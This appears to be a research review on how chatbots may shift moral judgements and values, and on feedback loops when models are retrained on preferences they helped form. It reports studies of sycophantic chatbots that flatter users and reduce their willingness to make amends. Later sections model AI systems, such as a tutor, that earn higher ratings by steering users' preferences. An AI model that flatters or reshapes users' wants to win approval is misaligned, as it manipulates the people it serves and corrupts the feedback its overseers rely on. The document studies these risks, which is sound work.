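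A chatbot that is usually right about spelling and fractions could therefore earn a child's trust, but it is less clear whether the child would also trust it about friendship or fairness. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, showed 6- to 9-year-olds pictures of identical robots and described each as having different abilities. Children trusted a robot that could think and remember over one that had feelings when the question was about facts, but not when it was about a social situation. This suggests that children don't automatically extend their trust from facts to social questions. However, the children saw only pictures, and a modern chatbot can seem both knowledgeable and caring.

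In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had 115 learners aged 8 to 18 build their own chatbots with language models and adjust settings such as how confident the answers sounded. Those aged 10 to 13 chose more confidence than those aged 14 to 18. Some learners deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and called them trustworthy because they did what they were built to do. Older students were more likely to associate trustworthiness with openness about limits. If the younger group kept their preference for confident answers into adulthood, they might reward such answers when rating AI systems. But the age difference suggests that children may outgrow this preference. The two groups were also small, with 24 and 15 students.

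Trust is also a poor guide to influence. Williams and colleagues found no relation between what children thought of the doll and whether they followed it. One boy said it always told the truth, although he had rejected all its answers and often scolded it. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), adults also rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI, yet AI advice on everyday moral dilemmas changed their judgements just as much. A survey in which teenagers say they distrust chatbots therefore can't show that chatbots don't affect their judgements.

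### Chatbots instructed to change moral judgements

The clearest evidence that a language model can change moral judgements comes from adults. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong no matter how much good they do, and the other from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results.

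The researchers measured how far people leaned towards each view with 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten of them, the harm produced a greater benefit, so the two views disagreed. In the other ten it did not, so both views rejected it. The method, called process dissociation, turns the answers into two scores:

U = P(reject the harm when it brings no greater benefit) − P(reject the harm when it does)

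D = P(reject the harm when it brings a greater benefit) / (1 − U)

U is the utilitarian score and D is the deontological score. Suppose a woman judges ten dilemmas in which the harm brings no greater benefit and ten in which it does. She rejects the harm in nine of the first ten and five of the second ten, so her U is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and her D is 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. If she later rejects the harm in only three of the second ten, her U rises to 0.6 while her D falls only to 0.75. The method can therefore detect a greater concern for results even in someone who still cares about rules.

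In the first study, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots and then judged it again. Each person had about 50 exchanges with the chatbot. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again. Right after the discussions, the group with the deontological chatbot scored higher on D by d = 0.90, and the group with the utilitarian chatbot scored higher on U by d = 0.98, where d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

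Lyu and colleagues call this decay slight and take the result as a sign of deep internalisation. That seems generous, since the two gaps had shrunk by about 40% and 25% in two weeks. At those rates, they would be about 0.04 and 0.17 after twelve weeks. But two measurements can't show whether those rates would hold, and part of the change may become permanent.

The first study also had no group without a chatbot, so its figures measure the gap between users of two opposing chatbots, not how far either chatbot moved its users. A second study, of 274 Americans, included a group that used no AI. Compared with that group, users of the deontological chatbot scored 0.77 higher on D and 0.75 lower on U. Users of the utilitarian chatbot scored 0.67 higher on U, with no detectable change in D.

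All participants then rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed. The researchers estimated how much of any change in these ratings was due to changes in the moral scores. The deontological chatbot's effect on D reduced people's willingness to vote for each policy, including abortion rights, firearm restrictions and the death penalty. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect. This is some evidence that the shift extended beyond the dilemmas. But the estimates depend on a statistical model of how moral scores affect policy views, and participants rated the policies in the same session.

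Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, used much shorter conversations. Their 53 participants, aged 23 on average, used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. For another four, they talked with a chatbot about something else. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above five and for strictness if it was below.

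Participants' ratings moved in the intended direction both times. When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. Teng and colleagues say that the effects strengthened over the two weeks. Their effect sizes did increase, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those straight after the conversation, so the data are better evidence that the shifts lasted than that they grew. Views on how severely to punish the wrongdoer changed little and inconsistently.

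The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. Ratings in the control condition also stayed stable, but they started near the middle and had less room to drift. Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. The researchers take this as a sign that participants did not notice the persuasion, though asking them directly would have been a better test.

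Such changes may spread further if people adopt the reasons along with the judgement, because someone who takes a principle from a chatbot can apply it to many more cases than someone who takes only a verdict. Landes and colleagues had a language model defend its moral advice with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Good reasons persuaded people no more than no reasons at all, although absurd ones may have reduced the effect. People seem to accept advice that looks good enough. Lyu and colleagues' participants had a better chance to pick up a principle, because they discussed 20 dilemmas with a chatbot that always argued from the same one.

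### Chatbots with no position to defend

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) studied a more ordinary kind of help than chatbots instructed to convert users to utilitarianism, which most children don't use. In three rounds, 200 American adults wrote advice on real dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better job in another city when their partner would rather stay. Before writing in the second round, 150 of them talked for up to ten minutes with a "thinking partner" (ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini) instructed to help them reason without recommending an action or advocating any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

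After each round, participants completed a questionnaire about what matters to them in life. The researchers calculated how much weight each person gave to personal concerns, such as independence and success, relative to social ones, such as security, tradition and the welfare of others. They then compared the changes in the two groups:

effect = (chat group after − chat group before) − (reading group after − reading group before)

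Conversation with an AI model moved people towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (d = 0.37 to 0.51), depending on the model. The shift occurred mainly because they rated success and status as more important; they did not report caring much less about others. All three models moved people in a similar direction. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models share an individualist, Western slant, though the experiment did not test this.

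The difference between the groups had almost disappeared by the next round, which used a new dilemma and no AI. This pattern is consistent with temporary priming. The comparison probably misses some of AI's effect, since the reading group also saw AI-written text. But the conversation took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so some of the difference may come from spending more time on the dilemma.

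A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. In one experiment, 800 adults discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a more critical one. Those with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. A second experiment with 804 people and invented conflicts found larger effects. Neither experiment tested whether the effects lasted.

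Participants in both experiments also rated the flattering responses about 9% higher in quality. Developers ask raters to judge quality, so the AI that made people less willing to repair a relationship would also have scored better in training.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. The AI in that experiment was also measurably flattering, but on average its advice made people's choices more alike, and more accurate where there was a correct answer. Making the AI more flattering weakened this convergence, so both studies indicate that extra flattery affects people's choices. The results may differ because of the subject matter. A person's view of her own quarrel involves her self-image, and there is often no correct answer to check it against. The researchers accept that flattery may do more harm on questions close to a person's identity. Many of the questions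 teenagers ask AI for advice about are of that kind.

### Why did some changes last and others fade?

Lyu et al. and Teng et al. found changes that lasted two weeks, while Rahman et al. found one that faded within the session. The experiments differ in several ways.

| Experiment | What the AI did | What people judged | Questions at the last test | Result at the last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, first study | Argued from one moral principle | Whether harmful acts were acceptable | The same dilemmas | Smaller but still clear after two weeks |
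| Teng and colleagues | Argued for a stricter or more lenient rating | How immoral particular acts were | The same acts | Still present after two weeks |
| Rahman and colleagues | Raised considerations without recommending anything | How important broad values were | A new dilemma and new questionnaire items | Almost gone by the next task |

The experiments differed most obviously in the chatbot's instructions. A chatbot that keeps arguing for one side gives people a conclusion to remember, while a neutral one mostly affects what they happen to be thinking about. But this probably doesn't fully explain the results, because the experiments also differed in whether they measured verdicts or values. A person can keep a verdict about one case simply by remembering it, whereas a value applies to many cases and is shaped by many other experiences. According to Rahman and colleagues, a person's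 overall ranking of values usually changes slowly, over years.

Teng and colleagues asked the same questions again two weeks later, so a participant who had rated the manager's favouritism a five may have remembered that answer and wanted to be consistent. Her judgement of that case would still have changed, but this is weak evidence that her values changed. Lyu and colleagues asked new questions in their second study, but only on the same day. Neither team asked new questions after two weeks, which would have been a much better test for a lasting change in values.

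A conversation that changes someone's values only briefly could still have lasting effects if they make an important decision before the change wears off. Suppose a chatbot makes a seventeen-year-old care slightly more about status for half an hour, and in that time she chooses a university course. Her values may return to normal the same day, but she will still take the course, with the friends and experiences that come with it. No experiment has tested whether this happens.

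Brief shifts could also affect the training data directly. Raters usually judge AI outputs right after reading them, when any priming would be strongest. Rahman and colleagues warn that a record of someone's values made just after a conversation with AI may partly reflect that conversation. Developers could reduce the problem by asking raters for their priorities before they rate outputs, or again some days later. The problem also applies to adults who grew up without AI, so preference data may contain some AI influence even if childhood use has no lasting effect.

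Rahman and colleagues say that repeated use might make temporary shifts permanent, or that people might get used to chatbots and respond less. None of these experiments can show which happens. Deliberate exercises can have effects that outlast a session. In one study Rahman and colleagues cite, a 30-minute exercise meant to strengthen concern for others still had a detectable effect four weeks later.

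### What nobody has measured in young people

A search found no studies that followed young people's values over months or years of AI use. Research on children and AI has mostly addressed other questions. Some of it examines how children judge machines. In *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that preschoolers considered it more appropriate to save a badly behaved human than a badly behaved robot. Research on teenagers tends to focus on their feelings and mental health. *Teens, Tech, and Talk*, a one-time survey from 2025, asked adolescents how they felt after talking to Snapchat's chatbot. It calls for longer studies of effects on identity and friendships.

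Reviews describe the same gap. Çeri and Yılmaz (2026), in *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction*, found so little research on AI use before age six that they relied partly on studies of older children and adolescents. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review, calls longer-term evidence on chatbot companions rare but growing. Its main example is a randomised trial that followed users for several weeks and measured outcomes such as loneliness and emotional reliance, but not values. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (2026) calls long-term research on young users a high priority, though its concern is their safety.

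For now, any estimate of the effect on children has to start from studies of adults, and it could be too high or too low. Vollmer and colleagues' results suggest that children give in to machines more easily than adults do. But children's views may also change again sooner, as their friends, teachers and circumstances change. Teng and colleagues' participants were 23 on average, an age when political attitudes seem most open to change, which makes them the closest to the group that matters most in the near term. But the study did not compare them with older or younger people.

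The mentoring trial in Bonn and Cologne is a useful model for a better study. Researchers could offer an ordinary AI tutor or companion to randomly chosen families, then measure children's values on new questions, in private, a year or two after the offer ended. It would be hard to keep the other families away from AI, since most teenagers already use it. Comparing two versions of a tutor, such as a flattering one and a more critical one, would avoid that problem. This would show whether the design of an AI system affects children's values, but not how those values would have developed without AI.

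## What happens when a model is retrained on preferences it helped to form?

Each round of the feedback loop takes years, so nobody can yet observe where repeated rounds lead. But researchers can use mathematical models to work out where the rounds would lead under given assumptions, and which measurements would reveal a change in people's values.

Long before machine learning, economists studied how forecasts can change the outcomes they predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the review *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast changes what people do and so invalidates itself. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. Suppose some voters like to back a winner, so a candidate gets 54% of the vote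 when a newspaper predicts 50%, and 58% when it predicts 60%. If the result varies continuously with the forecast, some forecast between 50% and 60% must be exactly right. A newspaper that published that forecast would look like an accurate observer, even though it had helped to produce the result.

### Models that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced the machine-learning version of this problem, in which deploying a model changes the data it was built to predict. Ordinary training treats the data as fixed, but here the data depend on the model through a function called the distribution map, written D(θ). The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and D(θ) is the data people produce once that model is in use. For a reward model, D(θ) would be the comparisons people make after living with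 the AI it helped to train.

One of the paper's examples, a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, can easily be applied to preferences. Suppose an app predicts how often two groups of people will choose a reassuring reply over a blunt one. Without the app, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second would choose the reassuring reply. But each percentage point that the app's prediction for a group is above or below 50% moves the group's actual share 0.3 points in the same direction. When the app predicts 60% for the first group, 63% choose the reassuring reply. Developers retrain the app to predict 63%, and then 63.9% choose it. After a few more rounds, both the prediction and the actual share settle at about 64.3%.

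That is a stable point: a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it is the best fit to the data it produces. It need not be the model with the smallest errors overall. To compare models fairly, Perdomo and colleagues judge each one on the data it would itself produce. They call the result the performative risk:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on data D, where the loss measures how badly the model fits a piece of data. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. In the app example, with squared error as the loss, the optimum is a prediction of 75% for the first group. Only 67.5% of the group would then choose the reassuring reply, so the prediction would be too high. But the group's choices would also be more one-sided and so easier to predict, and the average squared error would fall from 0.2296 to 0.2250.

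### When does retraining settle down?

Developers usually respond to changed data by retraining. In the theory, they repeatedly find the model with the lowest loss on the data that the previous model produced. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity, ε, limits how much people respond. The theory measures the difference between two sets of data by the earth mover's distance: if each set were a heap of sand, this would be the average distance the sand has to travel to turn one heap into the other. When developers change the model, the data may move by at most ε times the change in the parameters:

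distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′

In the app example, ε is 0.3.

The other two letters describe the loss. Smoothness, β, means the slope of the loss changes by at most β when the data or the parameters change by one unit. Strong convexity, γ, means the loss curves upwards like a bowl, with curvature of at least γ everywhere, so it has one lowest point.

The condition comes from combining the three. If two versions of a model have parameters that differ by one unit, their data differ by at most ε, so the slopes of their losses differ by at most εβ. For a loss with curvature γ, that can move the minimum by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below one, each round of retraining brings the two versions closer together. Five rounds remove at least 97% of the distance to the stable point when the ratio is 0.5, but might remove only 41% when it is 0.9.

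Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to settle if any one of the assumptions does not hold. In one example, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than a half and 0 otherwise, so the retrained model's prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Preferences would alternate in the same way if one generation rebelled against the tastes of its AI tutors and the next rebelled against the opposite tastes.

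The theorem does not directly cover the reward models that developers use now. Fitting the usual formula for how people choose between two outputs means minimizing a log loss. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that this loss is not strongly convex unless developers add a penalty term. Modern reward models are also large neural networks, whose loss is generally not even convex in their parameters.

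Farina and Perdomo's own result needs much weaker assumptions. The developer keeps every model that training has produced so far and picks one at random each time. They proved that this mixture of models becomes stable however people respond, even strongly or in sudden jumps, if the training method has "no regret". This means that its average loss over time approaches the loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Retraining on all the data collected so far, rather than only the latest, can qualify. In the example that alternates between 0 and 1, this retraining brings the predictions close to one half.

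This guarantee gives developers less reason to fear that they will be endlessly retraining to catch up with changes their own models cause. It is much less reassuring about people's values, because it means that no single alternative model would have fitted the collected data better on average, which could be true whatever values people ended up with.

### An illustration with cohorts

A simple calculation shows how far values could move while a model continues to fit them well. It is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from data. Suppose one scale measures how much weight people give to independence rather than to duties towards others. Let b be the no-AI baseline, the point on this scale that people would have reached had the AI system not been present. Each cohort ends up a fraction κ of the way from b to the values expressed by the model it grew up with. Developers then train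 a new model on that cohort's preferences, and training adds an error δ, which is the same every time:

cohort = b + κ × (previous model − b)

new model = cohort + δ

The error might be a slant that many models share, such as the individualist one that Rahman and colleagues suspect in today's chatbots. At the stable point, the new model is the same as the previous one, and solving the two equations gives

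cohort = b + κδ / (1 − κ)

model = b + δ / (1 − κ)

The table shows the distance above b when δ is 0.1, for strong influence (κ = 0.8) and weak influence (κ = 0.2). The first model learns from people who grew up without AI.

| | People, κ = 0.8 | Model, κ = 0.8 | People, κ = 0.2 | Model, κ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| First cohort | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
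| Second cohort | 0.144 | 0.244 | 0.024 | 0.124 |
| Third cohort | 0.195 | 0.295 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| Stable point | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.125 |

With strong influence, people eventually move 16 times as far as with weak influence, but the gap between the model and the people who trained it is 0.1 in every row. A developer who checked the model against its users' current values would therefore get the same result in both cases, and the same result as before AI had influenced anyone. To detect the drift, the developer would have to know b or κ.

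In this example, the circularity alone causes no drift. If δ is zero, the first model matches people exactly, the next cohort grows up with a model that expresses the values those people would have had anyway, and nothing changes. The loop amplifies a persistent error by a factor of 1/(1 − κ), which is 5 with strong influence and 1.25 with weak influence. Errors in random directions matter much less because they partly cancel. With κ at 0.8, such errors would typically put the model about 1.7 times the typical size of one error away from b.

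A lot depends on κ, which nobody has measured for AI. As a very rough comparison, the Chinese politics textbook's median persuasion rate of 8% corresponds to a κ of 0.08. If a childhood with AI had the same influence, people would settle less than 0.01 above the baseline. κ could be higher for AI, because a child may use it for much longer than students used the textbook, and for most subjects as well as for advice. It would be lower if the influence wore off by adulthood.

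The illustration is a special case of the theorem. If developers fit the model by squared error, κ takes the place of εβ/γ, and retraining converges whenever κ is below one. If κ were exactly one, each cohort would adopt the model's values completely, and every round would move people another 0.1 without limit.

### Why a stable point can be the worst choice

Perdomo and colleagues offered some reassurance about stable points by showing that, under their assumptions on the loss, every stable point lies within a certain distance of the performative optimum, and that this distance is small if people respond weakly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that this bound can be too loose to be informative, using a problem in which retraining reliably converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

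Here is a version with numbers. Let θ be how strongly a model's answers favour one side of an issue, from −1 to 1, and let z be how strongly people favour it. People go three-quarters as far as the model, so z = 0.75θ. The loss is

−θz + θ²/2

The first part rewards the model for favouring the same side as people, and the second penalises strong answers. For any given z, the best model has θ equal to z. If developers start with θ at 1, people move to 0.75, so the retrained model has θ at 0.75. People then move to 0.56, and so does the next model. After many rounds, both are at zero.

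The loss of successive models, each measured on the data it produces, rises from −0.25 to −0.14 and −0.08, and approaches zero, the highest possible value. Each new model is the best fit to the data developers have just collected, but it does worse than the previous one once people have responded to it. In Miller and colleagues' problem, this happens whenever ε is between γ/2β and γ/β (here, between 0.5 and 1), which is within the range where the theorem guarantees that retraining converges.

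"Worst" here refers only to the developer's loss. At the stable point in this example, neither the model nor the population leans to either side. Many parents would prefer that to the performative optimum, under which the population leans as far to one side as the model can push it. The performative optimum is the best model for a developer who is free to change people, so it can't be used to judge whether the change is good.

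Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, found a related problem: predictions that influence outcomes can be calibrated but inaccurate. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, an event happens in 70% of the cases given a 70% chance. Perdomo proved that developers can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however the predictions affect outcomes, as long as the outcomes fall within a fixed range. In one example, the probability that people choose an option is always within one percentage point of the published prediction. Predicting almost exactly 50% is then almost perfectly calibrated, but the average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this problem. Predicting 0% or 100% would reduce the error to 0.01, since nearly everyone would follow the prediction. Someone who saw only the data from the 50% predictions might conclude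 that predictions had no influence, even though they almost entirely determined how likely people were to choose the option.

### Learning what people prefer, or steering them

A developer can reduce a model's performative risk in two ways. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate them by comparing a new model θ with the current model φ:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's loss on the data people produce now, and reducing it is learning. The term in brackets is the change in loss caused by people's response to the new model. Reducing this term is steering, which means moving people towards preferences that are easier to predict or satisfy.

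The app that predicts choices between reassuring and blunt replies shows the difference. At the stable point, it predicts 64.3% for the first group, and its loss is 0.2296. If developers raise the prediction to 75%, the loss on current data rises to 0.2411, because the app now describes people's current preferences less accurately. But people respond by becoming more one-sided, which lowers the loss by 0.0161, to 0.2250. The loss ends up lower than at the stable point only because the app has steered people.

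Ordinary retraining reduces only the first term. The developers in the cohort illustration were only trying to fit the preferences they had collected, and the drift was a side effect. But they could start steering preferences without intending to. Suppose a company gives several versions of a tutor to different schools for a year and keeps the one that pupils rate highest at the end. Each version's ratings come from pupils whom that version has influenced. The company would be selecting for both terms, and it could not tell from the ratings alone how much of the winner's advantage came from better teaching and how much from pupils who had learned to like its style. An AI system that plans ahead could gain from changing people more directly, but this selection works even with systems that don't plan.

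Steering is not always harmful. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes to influence raters deliberately. When people don't choose according to the formula that a training algorithm assumes, the algorithm infers the wrong preferences. Researchers usually look for a formula that describes people better, but this paper tries to bring the way people express their preferences closer to the formula, partly through interface design. If this works as intended, it changes how people report their goals but not the goals themselves. That distinction is easier to maintain in a single rating task than over ten years of homework, during which a child may be working out her goals and how to express them at the same time.

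### How much could one company steer?

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure of a company's ability to steer people, called performative power. Take any change the company could make to its system, and work out how far it would move each person's data on average. Performative power is that average for the change that moves people most:

P = maximum over possible changes f of the average over people of E[distance(z, z_f)]

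Here z is what a person would do without the change, z_f is what the same person would do with it, and E is the expected value. The data could be clicks, purchases or answers to a questionnaire about values. A company with no performative power can learn people's preferences but can't profit from changing them, much like a trader who has to accept the market price.

Since the definition takes the maximum over the changes a company could make, an experiment that tests any one change gives a lower limit. For example, suppose a company could switch people like those in Cheng and colleagues' first experiment from the critical chatbot to the flattering one. Its performative power over how far they think they are in the right, measured right after the conversation, would be at least about one point on the seven-point scale. To find its power over lasting values, researchers would need to measure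 those values months or years later. Applying an experiment's result to a larger group also requires that participants don't influence one another, which is unrealistic for children in the same class.

To influence a population, a company needs both a strong effect on each user and a wide reach. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner imagine Google moving a price-comparison website down its search results, which can divert up to 66% of the clicks the site would get in first place. After allowing for visitors who don't come through Google and for searches where the site isn't near the top, they estimate that Google could influence about 30% of the site's traffic. An AI tutor can gain wide reach through a single government contract, as with xAI's system for El Salvador, where most students will presumably not choose their own tutor.

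Competition might limit this power. In a simple economic model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review, a monopoly has the most performative power, personalisation increases it, and two companies that offer perfect substitutes have none. Chatbots that store their users' history are not perfect substitutes, since a teenager who switches has to start again without hers. Performative power also measures only what one company could change on its own. If companies' models share a slant, as Rahman and colleagues suspect, each company could have little power individually while their products together shift the values of a whole cohort.

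### How well does the theory fit childhood?

The basic theory assumes that people have finished responding to one model before developers train the next. This assumption fits a navigation app much better than a childhood. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that traffic settles within hours of new directions, whereas borrowers may take years to adapt to a bank's new lending model. With today's nine-year-olds, developers would have to wait at least nine years, and the preferences those children eventually express in a rating task won't be a response to any one model. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution for cases where people adapt slowly and developers need real data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) also warns that a feedback loop's effects may become visible only after a model has been in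 use for some time.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, made the theory more realistic by letting people's response depend on their current state as well as on the model. They gave conditions under which retraining still settles, and they allowed some groups to respond faster than others, as children with their own phones might. In the simplest version, a fraction α of the data responds to the new model in each period and the rest stays as it was:

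new data = (1 − α) × old data + α × D(θ)

This is close to generational replacement. Suppose a new cohort replaces a quarter of adults every fifteen years, so that α is 0.25, and developers train on a cross-section of adults. In the cohort illustration with κ at 0.8, the average adult would be only 0.07 above the baseline after sixty years, even though the stable point is at 0.4. The early part of the path would matter far more to anyone alive now than the stable point. The average would move faster if most raters were young, or if using AI also changed older adults.

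A slow drift is also hard to distinguish from other changes over sixty years. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) models data as a mixture of people's response to the deployed model and an outside source that the model doesn't affect, but which can also change over time. If young adults in 2045 value independence more than their parents did, AI could be the cause, but so could smaller families or a long economic boom. The cohort illustration avoids this difficulty only by assuming that b never changes.

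As far as Kehrenberg and colleagues know, no one has measured a distribution map outside a simulation either. Researchers would have to deploy many different models and record how people respond to each, which can be expensive or unethical. With children, it would mean giving different groups different AI systems for years, and the results might not apply to later systems built differently. The theory is therefore better for showing what could happen than for estimating how likely it is.

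Some of the influence on children might not fit into a distribution map. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that their framework does not adequately capture what the philosopher Ian Hacking called the looping effect, in which classifying people creates and changes the categories. A tutor that keeps telling a boy he is a "visual learner" might lead him to see himself that way and choose his subjects to match. The label would then affect what kind of person he tries to be, as well as which answers he prefers.

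The most serious mismatch with childhood is that the basic theory leaves out history. In the theory, deploying the same model always produces the same data, so developers could undo a model's effects by bringing back an earlier one. Effects on individuals often can't be undone. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a hospital model that predicts a high risk of death. Doctors may respond by withdrawing life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. Retraining the model might help later patients but can't help that one. Similarly, a better tutor in 2036 won't let someone who is already nineteen repeat their childhood.

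Whether a population could recover depends on where children get the rest of their values. In the cohort illustration, every cohort starts from the same baseline b, so if developers removed the error δ, later cohorts would gradually return to b. But children also learn from parents and teachers, who may themselves have grown up with AI. Suppose a fraction λ of each cohort's starting point comes from the previous cohort's values and the rest from b. People then settle at

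b + κδ / ((1 − κ)(1 − λ))

With weak influence (κ = 0.2) and λ at 0.75, people's values end up 0.1 above the baseline, four times as far as before. If λ is 1, children take their starting point entirely from the previous cohort. Values then never settle, and each cohort moves another 0.02 away from the baseline. As they drift, the gap between the model and the people stays at 0.1. If developers then found and removed the error, the drift would stop, but people's values would stay where they were, because nothing in the process would bring them back.

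## Does training on human approval reward an AI for changing what people want?

A system trained to win someone's approval can sometimes get a higher rating by steering her towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Whether training favours this depends on when she gives the rating and how far into the future the training objective counts rewards. Ordinary retraining can also shift people's values, even when nobody gains from the shift.

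### A model in which preferences can change

Researchers often describe a system that acts over time as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and a reward function scores the step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total score over the planning horizon H, the number of steps that count. Because the reward function is fixed, this model can't represent a change in what a person wants.

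Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, added a second kind of state to represent the person doing the evaluating. They call it θ, a letter that performative prediction uses for a model's parameters but that here describes a human being. In their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, an action can change both the world and the person:

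probability of the next s′ and θ′ = T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

score of the step = R_θ(s, a, s′)

θ includes everything that affects how the person evaluates the system, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. Carroll and colleagues chose this broad meaning because current methods of learning a reward function from people can't separate these things. A change in θ may therefore be much smaller than a change in values. Someone who rates a chatbot more generously after a compliment has already moved to a different θ.

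A person whose preferences change can score the same action differently at different times. This isn't a problem if one policy is best under every set of preferences she could come to have. When no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous, and whoever chooses the scoring rule has to decide whether to favor her present preferences or those she might develop.

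To say that a system influenced someone, we also need to know what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with one of doing nothing. A policy influences the person if

P(path of θ over time | policy) ≠ P(path of θ over time | doing nothing)

A training objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy influences the person in this sense, but not if even one leaves their preferences to develop as they would have anyway. A fourteen-year-old whose tastes were already going to change counts as influenced only if the AI alters how those tastes are likely to change. The AI need not intend the influence, which may be good or bad.

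### Scoring at each moment and scoring at the end

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Showing him conspiracy theories for one step turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing for one step turns him back. Bob originally rates doing nothing at +10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates doing nothing at −100 and being shown conspiracy theories at +100.

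Suppose the training objective adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, based on his preferences at that step. If the system shows him conspiracy theories at every step, it loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each later one, for a total of 100H − 200 over H steps. Doing nothing scores 10H. Influencing Bob therefore scores higher when H is greater than two, and the best policy is then to change his preferences, even though he strongly objects at the start.

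Alternatively, Bob could judge every step at the end, with his final preferences, since people often understand an experience better afterwards. But a converted Bob approves even of the step that converted him, so the total no longer includes his original −100, and influence is rewarded from the first step.

| Steps | Doing nothing, either way of scoring | Influence, scored moment by moment | Influence, scored by final preferences |
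|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 |

The numbers are invented, and a critic could say that they create the problem. If conversion is so terrible, perhaps the original Bob should give it −10,000. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and so on without end. Adding up the two selves' scores assumes that both use the same scale, which the model doesn't guarantee.

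Another of their examples shows how much depends on this assumption. A person first scores the system's inaction at 5 and its influence on him at 0. Being influenced makes him more generous, so he then scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. He prefers inaction both before and after the change. Yet if the scores he gives at each of five steps are added up, the system gets 25 points for doing nothing throughout and 85 for influencing him four times and then stopping. The highest-scoring policy goes against his preferences at both times because influence raises the scores he gives to both options.

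### A tutor that depends on its pupil's satisfaction

Bob's numbers could also apply to a twelve-year-old who has an AI tutor and likes to solve maths problems herself. Each month, the tutor can either let her work alone or give her finished solutions with plenty of praise. At first she scores working alone at +10 and getting finished solutions at −100. After a month of finished solutions she depends on them, so she scores them at +100 and working alone at −100.

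If the company adds up her monthly ratings over a ten-month school year, a tutor that leaves her to work scores 100 points and one that gives her solutions scores 800. If it asks her only once, at the end, to rate the whole year, the tutor that gives her solutions scores 1,000. Under either rule, the tutor that changes what she wants from a tutor scores highest, and her satisfaction at the end would be sincere.

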